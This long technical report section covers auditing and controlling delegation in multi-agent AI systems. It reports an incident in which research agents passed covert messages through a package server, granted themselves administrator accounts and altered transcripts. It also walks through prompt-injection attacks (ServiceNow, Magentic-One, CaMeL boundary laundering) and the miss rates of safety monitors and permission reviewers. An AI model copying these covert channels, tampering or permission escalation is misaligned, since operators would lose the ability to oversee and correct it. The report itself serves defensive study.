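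OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, and agents were posting again by 8 July. Giving each run its own credential might not have stopped them, since posting required only the permissions needed to install packages, but it would have let responders list the runs that were writing to the server. Later, account names also became poor evidence of who was acting, no better than names typed into a wiki, because agents could create accounts themselves. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

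The network address of each sandbox could serve as a fallback if the operator records which run had which address at what time.

### What monitoring tools record

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for multi-agent applications whose logs feed an anomaly detector. Its logging layer records each run as a chronological series of events. The opening event holds the user's inputs and a description of the application, such as its agents, tasks and tools. Each agent's work has a start event and a finish event. Between these, the layer logs an event for every model call, with its input, output, duration and token counts (tokens are the units of text a model processes), and one for every use of a tool. Errors have their own event type, and a closing event holds the final result and the total usage.

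These events are general enough to work on different platforms. Solomon and colleagues built their test applications on two, and name CrewAI and LangGraph as examples of platforms the logging should suit. In the invoice system, LumiMAS would record that the payments agent started a task, called its model, used the payment tool and finished. It has no field for who delegated the work, though an analyst might be able to guess that from the task description.

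OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does, comes closer. A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation. Each span links to the operation that caused it, so the trace also records the parent task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds operations for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool, along with fields for the agent's identifier, version and conversation. According to Greptime (2026), a software vendor's guide, version 1.41 separates calls to remote agents from calls within the same program. This is useful because a remote call may reach a system whose logs the operator cannot read.

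| Needed in the log | LumiMAS | OpenTelemetry | RFC 8693 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Yes | Yes, if available | Yes, with delegation |
| Delegating agent | No field | Through the parent span | As a prior actor, if the server includes it |
| Original requester | No field | No standard field | Yes |
| Permissions in force | No field | No standard field | Scope |
| Tool call | Yes | Yes | No |

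The OpenTelemetry entries for requester and permissions refer to the fields it requires or recommends when one agent invokes another. Developers can add other fields, but two companies may then record the same fact under different names. The simplest way to get a complete record is to copy the requester, actor and scope from the token into the span whenever an agent makes a call. The token itself should stay out of the log, because anyone who can read the log might be able to reuse it.

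The agent conventions still have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now redirects readers to a separate repository. A detector built on these field names will probably need to be revised.

### Messages outside the official channel

A framework can log only the messages that pass through it. OpenAI provides an official collaboration tool for some multi-agent work, but the agents on the board communicated through a package server, so even a perfect log of the official tool would have shown no conversation.

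Agents can leave messages in any shared resource they can write to, including in places where nobody expects text. In May the agents put notes in files, and in July they switched to directory names. Wijk and colleagues found other methods on the same server. OpenAI also describes agents in training that wrote messages into web addresses stored on a shared index page.

| Where the message was | Log that could record it |
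|---|---|
| Contents of a file on the package server | Uploads and downloads |
| Name of a directory | Directory creation and directory listings |
| Descriptive fields attached to a stored entry | Changes to metadata |
| Invented page names that the server was asked to fetch | The server's outgoing requests, including failed ones |
| Edits to an outside wiki | Outgoing web traffic, with full addresses and request types |
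| Files on an outside storage service | Outgoing web traffic, with volumes |

The log has to cover reading as well as writing. If run A creates a directory at 10:00 and run B lists the parent directory at 10:05, B may have received a message without downloading anything, and a log of downloads would miss it. The July board worked this way. The agents' reading tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, and the investigators think the agents chose the entries' opening letters to bring messages to the top.

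Linking writes to reads produces many false leads. If 1,000 runs install the same package and the first one causes the server to store it, the log contains 999 apparent links from that run to the others, though none of them is a message. An analyst can discard most of these by ignoring known packages and looking at entries that the agents named or wrote themselves.

Network logs are also incomplete. If traffic is encrypted, a monitor may see which site an agent contacted but not the page or the text, unless the operator routes the traffic through a proxy that can decrypt it. An intermediary can hide the real destination. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had a public screenshot service query Hugging Face, then read the reply from the resulting image. A log of the first destination would have shown only the screenshot service.

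OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents sent through Artifactory in the period. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but did not investigate it carefully, and the estimate excludes files exchanged through outside services. Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending a common baseline of identity and network monitoring across its research systems and adding sensors on the host machines. This monitoring leaves fewer messages unrecorded, but no operator can list in advance every field an agent might use to leave a note. Giving each run its own storage, or making shared storage read-only, removes some of these channels.

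### Keeping the log out of the agents' reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, a claim outside the investigators' scope. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages from the board. They thought it unlikely, but agents had gained administrator rights over the underlying cluster by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. An independent copy of each message, made when it was written, would have shown whether any were deleted.

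For this reason, something other than the agent should write the log. Agents' calls can pass through a gateway that records each one and immediately sends the record to a separate machine. The gateway's credential for that machine should let the gateway add records but not change or delete them, and the agents should have no access to the credential.

Hashes can reveal later changes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each record's hash can include the one before it:

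hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If somebody changes record 40, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. The operator needs to keep a recent hash outside the log, because an intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the chain from record 40 onwards. Hashing also can't detect records that were false when they were written, such as one with a false name that an agent supplied and the gateway didn't check.

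The NIST concept paper asks how agents can log their "actions and intent" so that others can verify them. A gateway can do this for actions, but intent is harder because most of the evidence for it comes from the agent's own messages and chain of thought.

### Cost and privacy

The basic fields take up little space: a million records at 500 bytes each fill half a gigabyte. Full transcripts are far larger, and many of those from July ran to millions of tokens each. Reading them also costs money. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, although that sum also covered their analysis of the board.

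Operators often save money by keeping only a sample of records, which works poorly for delegation chains. If a system keeps one record in ten at random, a chain of three records survives intact one time in a thousand (0.1³). Sampling whole chains raises this to one in ten, but the system still discards 90% of the rare cases it is supposed to catch. Operators would do better to keep the basic fields for every call and store less of the message text.

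Privacy is also a reason to limit what logs record. Invoices contain names and bank details, and agents may repeat them in messages and in their reasoning. OpenTelemetry leaves message contents out unless the developer opts in. Jones recommends putting as little personal data as possible into tokens, and mentions pseudonyms for users. A log can identify the clerk as "requester 4471" and keep the real name in a separate file. Investigators can still rebuild the chain of requests as long as the label stays the same.

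Leaving out all message text would go too far, however, because full transcripts showed who wrote the board's messages and why the agents joined the attack. A compromise is to encrypt the text, let investigators open it only after an alert, and delete it after a fixed period. That period has to be longer than detection is likely to take. OpenAI's decisive alert came 68 days after the first note, so a 30-day limit would have erased the text from the first 38 days.

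## Finding unexpected delegation chains

An operator can find many unauthorised chains without statistics if a log records who handed what to whom. The operator lists the hand-offs that the system's design allows and compares them with the hand-offs in the log.

### Comparing two graphs

The operator first writes down the permitted communication graph. In the invoice system, this graph contains the eight authorised links between agents, plus a link from each agent to each of its tools. The operator should also note what each link may carry. For example, the coordinator may send tasks to the other four agents, but they may send back only results and questions.

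He and colleagues derive this graph, which they call the static graph, from the system's specifications, including each agent's role and tool list. They warn that systems in practice often do not enforce those lists, so an agent may be able to call a tool that isn't on its list.

Next, the operator builds the observed graph. Every log record with a sender and a receiver becomes a link, and the parent-task field joins links into chains. The comparison is then a subtraction:

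unexpected links = observed links − permitted links

Suppose the log for one morning contains these messages between agents:

| Link | Messages | Permitted |
|---|---:|---|
| Coordinator to inbox, and back | 24 | Yes |
| Coordinator to records, and back | 24 | Yes |
| Coordinator to payments, and back | 18 | Yes |
| Coordinator to mail, and back | 18 | Yes |
| Inbox to payments | 1 | No |

The inbox agent has directly told the payments agent to pay an invoice. This is one message out of 85, so an alarm on traffic volume would almost certainly miss it. The link check catches it at once because the pair is not on the list. Somebody should then check whether a developer added a shortcut without updating the list.

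Subtracting in the other direction is also useful. If no run has used a permitted link for months, the operator can probably remove it.

Some violations involve only one agent. The payments agent might pay 5,600 dollars, or the mail agent might write to an address that is not on file. In such cases, He and colleagues would mark the agent itself as anomalous, and they keep this mark separate from the status of its links. An agent can behave properly while receiving a malicious message, and resetting it or reducing its permissions does not help then, because the problem is what others send it.

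### Checks on whole paths

A chain can consist entirely of permitted links and still be wrong as a whole. The invoice system might have these rules:

| Check | Rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | At most two hand-offs, counted from the clerk | A chain reaches a fourth hand-off |
| Fan-out | One payment task per invoice | The coordinator creates six payment tasks for invoice 881 |
| Loops | No agent receives a task that descends from one of its own | The coordinator and the payments agent keep passing invoice 881 back and forth |
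| Required steps | A records look-up before every payment | A payment has no look-up before it |
| Origin | The clerk's request is the reason for every payment | An outside email orders a payment |

The loop check has to follow tasks rather than messages. In every normal payment, the coordinator messages the payments agent and the agent replies, so a check that followed messages would raise a loop alert on every one.

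*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) measured how much attacks lengthen delegation chains. The experiments used AgentNet, a system in which each agent does part of a task and decides which agent should get the rest. One of the four agents was malicious. With agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, a task normally took an average of 2.9 hops. When the malicious agent kept asking for the work back, or declared itself the coordinator, the average rose to about 36.

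Attacks that falsified the answer were much less visible in the number of hops, taking between 0.7 and 1.6 times as many as normal. Two of the five methods succeeded every time the malicious agent got a task that the system could otherwise solve. A limit on hops therefore protects mainly against wasted time and money.

### Where an instruction began

Suppose a supplier's email contains a normal invoice followed by a claim that the clerk has approved an extra $4,900 payment. The inbox agent includes the claim in its result. The coordinator reads it and orders the payment, and the payments agent pays.

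Both links are permitted, the depth is two, there is no loop, and the amount is under the limit. Even the original requester in the log is correct, because the clerk did ask for the morning's invoices and the parent tasks lead back to that request. The only thing wrong with the chain is that the decision to make this payment came from the email.

An origin check labels each piece of text with its source and keeps the label as the text moves between agents. This is difficult because anything a model has read can affect what it writes. Once the coordinator has read an email, a cautious system has to treat everything the coordinator writes as possibly influenced by that email, so it would flag every genuine payment too. The system can't ignore outside text either, because the amount of each payment has to come from an invoice. It needs to accept values from outside text while preventing that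 text from determining which actions the agents take.

CaMeL, a defence for single agents, splits the agent into two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text, and its answers enter the program only as values.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when agents call one another. In the test, a user asked a coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. All three agents ran CaMeL, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.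 Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The invoice system has the same weakness between the coordinator and the payments agent.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The software that runs the programs refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. The researchers tested it on five models, with 949 attack cases for each:

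| Defence | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate defences used boundary laundering. But the gap between 0.2% and zero is small, and the attacks may have been fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model might do better. Multi-CaMeL also lets outside data determine which of the program's existing branches runs. A false invoice could still lead to a payment if the program pays every invoice that matches an order.

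### Authority along the whole chain

A chain may also carry more authority than the person who started it has. To prevent this, the operator extends the overlap rule for two scopes to everyone in the chain:

S(chain) = S(requester) ⊓ S(agent 1) ⊓ … ⊓ S(agent n)

The chain may do only what every participant may do, so the lowest spending limit applies.

Suppose a trainee who may approve up to 2,000 dollars asks the invoice system to pay a bill of 4,000 dollars. The operator has capped the coordinator at 10,000 dollars, and the payments agent's limit is still 5,000. If the payments agent checks only its own limit, it will pay the bill. It should refuse, because the chain's limit is the lowest of the three, 2,000 dollars. Comparing graphs would not reveal the problem, because the trainee may use the coordinator and the coordinator may use the payments agent.

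The overlap rule can be too strict when an agent has access that its users are deliberately denied. A trainee who isn't allowed to see a supplier's bank details might reasonably ask whether they have changed, but the rule would stop the records agent from checking. The operator can solve this by creating a separate permission for the yes-or-no answer and granting it to trainees, but has to do so for each such service.

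The operator must also decide who counts as a participant. In the previous example, the supplier who wrote the email isn't in the delegation chain, although the email caused the payment. The same gap appeared in a commercial product in 2025.

### How one agent recruited another at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find and call on one another when they cannot finish a task alone. AppOmni, a security company, found in a test that an attacker could use this feature to make a harmless agent recruit a more powerful one. AppOmni does not report any real attack of this kind.

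The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up one agent that summarised and categorised tickets and another that could read and change records. He then created an attacker account that could write tickets but not read other people's, and used it to put hidden instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and got the second agent to copy a confidential ticket into the attacker's own. ServiceNow's protection against such instructions was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights.

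By default, ServiceNow's platform put agents deployed to the same assistant on one team and let them discover each other. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello calls what the agents did "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow told him that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation.

A link check would therefore have passed the hand-off. The overlap rule would have passed it too, because the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator, who was allowed to read both tickets. The rule would have flagged the hand-off if the chain had included the ticket's author, who could not read the confidential ticket. So a sound rule would count as a participant anyone whose text the agents treat as an instruction, which requires the origin labels described above.

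AppOmni advises companies to separate agents into small teams and to require a person's approval for powerful tools. Splitting fifteen agents that can all call one another into five separate teams of three reduces the number of permitted links from 15 × 14 = 210 to 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. AppOmni also recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. That would have worked here, because categorising a ticket does not require copying another one. AppOmni sells a product that does this monitoring, and its report gives no error rates for the product.

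*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes two other demonstrated attacks that a simple graph could miss. In one, by the security group Unit 42, a research agent hid an instruction in its reply to a financial assistant, which bought ten shares without the user seeing the purchase. The instruction travelled up the chain in what looked like an ordinary result. In the other, researcher Johann Rehberger showed how one coding agent could rewrite another's configuration file to make it run the attacker's code. The agents exchanged no messages, so the observed graph would contain the link only if the operator had logged changes to the file.

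### SentinelAgent

SentinelAgent, built by He and colleagues, combines the graph comparison with an overseer that uses language models to judge content. The overseer runs alongside the working agents. Its event monitor collects traces and turns them into a graph, its behaviour analyser examines the graph, and its risk responder writes alerts and suggests repairs.

Before the system starts work, a language model reads the specifications and predicts normal and abnormal behaviour for each agent. Security experts then correct these predictions and add their own rules. The result includes a library of attack paths, which are sequences of steps that have led to harm or plausibly could.

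While the system runs, the analyser uses fixed rules to check permissions and language models to check content. Granite Guardian, an IBM model, checks for attempts to override an agent's instructions and for faulty tool calls. LlamaFirewall checks for malicious instructions in messages between agents. If a run matches a path in the library, the analyser repeats the content checks with a lower alarm threshold. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person. This makes the checks more sensitive on risky paths without adding false alarms elsewhere.

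He and colleagues sort the problems into three tiers:

| Tier | Question | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the final result violate the user's request or the safety rules? | The clerk's report lists a payment that nobody wanted |
| 2 | Did one agent or tool cause the fault? | The payments agent ignored its limit |
| 3 | Did the fault arise from several steps that looked harmless separately? | An email's instruction passed through three agents |

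The first case study is the email assistant. In one attack, an email asked the assistant to reply and forward the message, and the assistant's responder sent a malicious link to someone else in the user's name. In the other, a friendly email asked what the user was doing right now, and the responder checked the calendar and revealed a private dinner. Whether the second case is an anomaly depends on the policy, because the responder's instructions told it to check the user's availability and explain any conflict.

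The second case study used Magentic-One. A user asked it to open a file and process the contents. The file contained a claim that it could be read only by running it as a program, along with a forged conversation in which the user approved this. The coordinator accepted the forgery and had the program run, and the program uploaded a private settings file to an outside server. In another version, an agent had to write the program. When the program failed, the coordinator asked for a correction and had it run again. The attack path combined a normal file-reading path with the start of a normal code-running path, so each part looked familiar. An origin check would have shown that the user's supposed approval came from the file.

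He and colleagues say that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both studies, but case studies do not establish error rates. Their appendix shows six attack runs, two on the email assistant and four on Magentic-One. Even if SentinelAgent caught all six, its recall could still be well below 100%, since a detector that catches only 61% of attacks would catch all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also assumes that the six were a random sample of attacks, but the researchers designed them. They give no count of false alarms on normal runs. They acknowledge that the overseer, because it is based on a language model, can make things up or be fooled by malicious text.

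### Tests that report error rates

A separate paper also called *SentinelAgent*, by Patil (2026), does report error rates. It describes a delegation service for US government agencies that uses a language model only to judge intent and ordinary software for everything else. The service issues a token for each hand-off and blocks any hand-off that would give the recipient more authority than the sender has. It then checks each call an agent makes against a list of permitted calls, and each output against a list of permitted types.

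Patil tested the service on 516 scenarios. It stopped all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 366 harmless cases. The separate results are more informative:

| Check | Attacks caught, of 150 |
|---|---:|
| Permitted calls only | 130 |
| Permitted output types only | 20 |
| Both | 150 |

Together, the checks on calls and outputs caught everything, so the intent check added nothing. On its own, the intent check caught only 13% of carefully reworded requests. This suggests that operators should rely first on firm limits on what an agent can do, and only then on judging its stated purpose.

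The perfect score probably overstates how well the service would work elsewhere, because Patil wrote both the attacks and the rules that stop them. In the simulation, each output carried a label giving its type, and the output check compared these labels. A real agent that hid a demographic profile inside an ordinary summary would not label it as a profile. Patil calculates that zero false alarms in 366 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a system with 10,000 harmless hand-offs a day would produce 100 false alarms.

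Laws and colleagues tested how well an auditor can identify the malicious agent after an attack. Each agent signs its step and includes a hash of the previous step, and a language model reads the record. Signature checks and the model together identified the culprit in 98% of attacks. In four of the 13 types of attack, though, the signature check could only narrow the blame to two agents, the sender and the receiver.

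The 98% figure measures how well the model identified who was responsible after being told that an attack had taken place, not how well it detected attacks. The researchers chose this setup because they expect users to call the auditor when they already suspect something. They did not test the auditor on harmless runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. They also assumed that malicious agents do not work together, so the result is a poor guide to collusion.

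### Systems without a fixed graph

The main weakness of comparing graphs is that many systems have no fixed graph to compare with. A coordinator may create agents during a run, choose tools it has never combined before, and change its plan when a step fails. He et al. considered treating every unpredicted path as an attack, but rejected the idea because it would cause too many false alarms. A list that permits everything avoids false alarms but also catches nothing, as happened at ServiceNow.

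Delegation rules can apply to roles instead of named agents. If the coordinator creates 30 payments agents at the end of the month, a list of named agents needs 60 new links, one in each direction for every agent. A rule that coordinators may assign tasks to payments agents already covers the new agents. The platform has to assign the roles, because an agent that chose its own could call itself a coordinator.

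Another option is to create a new permitted graph for each run. CaMeL in effect does this, because its planning model writes the program before any model reads outside text. This makes agents less useful, since they cannot freely change the plan in response to what they find. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

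If nobody can plan the delegation path in advance, the user can still limit which agents may be on it. In the protocol that Laws and colleagues propose, the user signs a list of allowed agents and a deadline, and every agent checks both before accepting work. The agents may choose any route within the list. This keeps out unlisted agents but doesn't protect against a malicious agent on the list, so the protocol also needs the auditor.

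When a chain crosses between companies, a further problem is proving that both sides agreed to a new link. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signed evidence for each link that requires no shared authority or predefined workflow. In their test, all 30 properly signed tasks passed, and the verifier rejected a false claim that carried only the receiving side's signature. The evidence added about 42 milliseconds to a task that took 771. One rejected claim is weak evidence that the design would withstand a determined attacker.

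An operator can set some rules without listing the agents, such as requiring that every chain start with a person, that authority never increase along it, and that no chain exceed a certain depth. OpenAI could not have listed in advance the tens of thousands of agents it launched in July, but a rule against messages between agents on different tasks would have covered them all. To apply that rule, OpenAI would have had to include the package server in the observed graph.

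## Judging requests for wider permissions

Comparing a chain with its permissions shows when an agent has exceeded them, but sometimes the permissions are too narrow for a legitimate task, and the agent should ask for more. A well-designed agent asks fairly often, because it starts with few permissions and can't know in advance which tools or records a task will need. If the operator grants broad permissions at the start, the agent holds them even when it doesn't need them, and anyone who takes control of it with a malicious email gains them too.

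*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends granting extra authority only for the action that needs it. An agent needs one credential to request another, so the paper proposes a basic identity that only proves which program is asking. The system issues the permission separately, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed action.

### How agents ask

Many web applications already use incremental consent under OAuth. A calendar application first asks to read a user's appointments and asks for permission to change them only when the user tries to move one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, has similar rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps, which would look like this if the invoice system's payment service used them:

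1. The payments agent tries to pay an invoice for 7,400 dollars with a token that covers payments up to 5,000.
2. The service refuses with the error "insufficient_scope" and names the scope that the payment needs.
3. The agent's software adds this scope to the ones it requested before and applies for a new token.
4. The authorisation server asks the clerk, if necessary, and issues the token.
5. The software retries the payment. If it still fails after a few attempts, the software treats the refusal as permanent.

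Step 3 keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but it also lets a long-running agent accumulate scopes unless the operator makes them expire. The rules recommend that the software track its attempts to get more scope, which would give a monitor a list of requests to examine. But authorisation is optional in MCP, so an operator can't assume that every server supports these steps. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, points out that OAuth systems have used this kind of step-up for many years.

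Coding agents usually ask for wider permissions through a prompt on the screen. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Before running a command outside those limits, it asks the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that users can approve a single action or grant a broader permission for the session or longer. The broader permission is convenient, but later actions of the same kind then run without a request.

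Kolhe recommends sending approvals for sensitive actions through a channel that agents can't reach, such as a push notification. Otherwise an agent might accept a forged approval, as Magentic-One did when a file contained an invented conversation with its user.

### What makes a request suspicious

An agent may request more access than its task requires, even when the task justifies some access. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

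A request that an agent repeats after a refusal deserves more attention, though it may be innocent, since developers design agents to look for other ways to finish a task when they are refused. It is more worrying if the agent takes the refused request to a second agent, which may not know about the refusal. Small requests can also add up to a large one, so a monitor should compare the agent's current permissions with its original ones as well as with yesterday's. An agent's stated reason for a request may also conflict with the log, for example if it claims an approval that nobody gave.

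An operator could turn these features into a score. The points below are invented, and the operator would need to adjust them using past requests with known outcomes.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---:|
| The task explains the request, but it is larger or lasts longer than necessary | 1 |
| The task does not explain the request | 2 |
| The agent repeats a refused request to the same person | 1 |
| The agent takes a refused request to someone else | 3 |
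| Recent increases have at least doubled the original limit | 2 |
| The log contradicts the stated reason | 3 |

Requests with fewer than 3 points go to the clerk as usual. Those with 3 or more go to a security reviewer first. Here are four requests from the payments agent:

| Request | Points |
|---|---:|
| It asks the clerk to allow one payment of 7,400 dollars for an invoice that matches an order | 0 |
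| It asks the clerk to raise its permanent limit from 9,500 to 10,000 dollars to pay an invoice for 9,900; this is its tenth increase of 500 dollars in a month | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The clerk refuses to let it edit a supplier's bank details, so it asks the coordinator and claims that the clerk agreed | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| The clerk refuses a payment of 18,000 dollars because no order is on file; the agent asks again, saying that an order now exists, but the records agent still finds none | 1 + 3 = 4 |

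The second request would have scored only 1 point without the check for accumulated increases. The coordinator could not grant the third request under the overlap rule, but the attempt is still a reason to investigate the agent.

The fourth request is harmless. The purchasing manager signed the missing order an hour after the refusal and emailed a scan to the invoice inbox, but nobody entered it in the records. The request still scores higher than the one that would finish doubling the agent's limit. A fraudster could have sent an equally convincing scan, so the reviewer needs to phone the manager. A high score should therefore lead to a check like this rather than an automatic refusal, which would have blocked a genuine payment.

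### Approval fatigue

Sending requests to people works only if those people read them. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can be critical in other settings. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe.

To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had an outside vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own systems.

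People did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---:|
| They approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
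| A model handled safe actions and asked them about the rest | 53.9% |
| They wrote rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

The prompts were few and plainly worded, which probably helped. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read private messages.

In the second group, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of what it flagged. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. The effectiveness of an alert that ends in a prompt therefore depends on how the user answers.

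*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period among people who review code written by agents. Across 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval rates for code written by people declined in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

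Some users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompts. Prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files contributed to 31 of the reports.

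More prompts can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without thinking. It did not test real reviewers, but Anthropic's figures suggest the same. Operators also have reason to be careful about learning from past approvals. Someone who clicked "allow" 200 times may have been tired or in a hurry, so those clicks are poor evidence that the requests were harmless.

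### Automated reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built reviewers that take over most of these decisions. OpenAI's version is called auto-review. When Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. Repeated refusals stop the run.

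*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without auto-review, the user would have received 720 prompts.

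Trębacz and colleagues estimated how often auto-review refuses acceptable requests by running it on requests that OpenAI users had approved in March 2026. It refused 0.9% of them. This is a false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve, and some of them may have approved requests without checking them. The researchers measured recall on synthetic cases. Some involved an overeager agent, which tries to help but goes further than the user would accept. Others involved prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

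Anthropic's reviewer, auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit the current project without review, since users can undo those edits. A classifier checks riskier actions, including shell commands and the launch of subagents, in two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking. The second reconsiders anything the first flagged, reasoning step by step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

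The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to win approval, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

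#### Checks when work changes hands

Auto mode also reviews work as it passes to a subagent and back. A subagent receives its task as though a user had written it, so anything the coordinator asks for looks authorised to the subagent. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the hand-off, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request, and can refuse it. In the invoice system, this check could catch a payment that the coordinator ordered but the clerk never requested.

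The return check looks for a subagent that started properly but then read a malicious page. It examines everything the subagent did. If something looks wrong, it still passes the result to the coordinator with a warning, so the coordinator may act on it. Anthropic doesn't report separate error rates for the two checks.

#### Error rates

An independent test, AmPermBench, gave much worse results for auto mode. According to a second-hand summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the researchers wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as deleting old code branches. Claude Opus judged the resulting 253 actions, and people checked its judgements.

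| Reviewer and test cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auto-review: real requests that users approved | 0.9% | |
| Auto-review: synthetic overeager actions | | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections | | 0.7% |
| Auto mode: 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode: 52 real overeager actions | | 17% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | | 5.7% |
| Auto mode: 253 actions in AmPermBench | 19.8% | 81.0% |

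Misses are harmful or unauthorised actions that the reviewer allowed, so recall is 100% minus the miss rate. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes any that nobody noticed.

AmPermBench placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to test whether auto mode could tell them apart. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, so 81% is too pessimistic for daily use. But the weakness the benchmark exposed matches Anthropic's account. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. About 93 of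 the 253 actions also never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows those kinds of action without review.

Despite these error rates, auto mode did better than tired human testers in Anthropic's study, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands while they blocked 13.6%. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

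Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Most of Claude's advantage came from the models themselves, since attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed. Auto-review made a larger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

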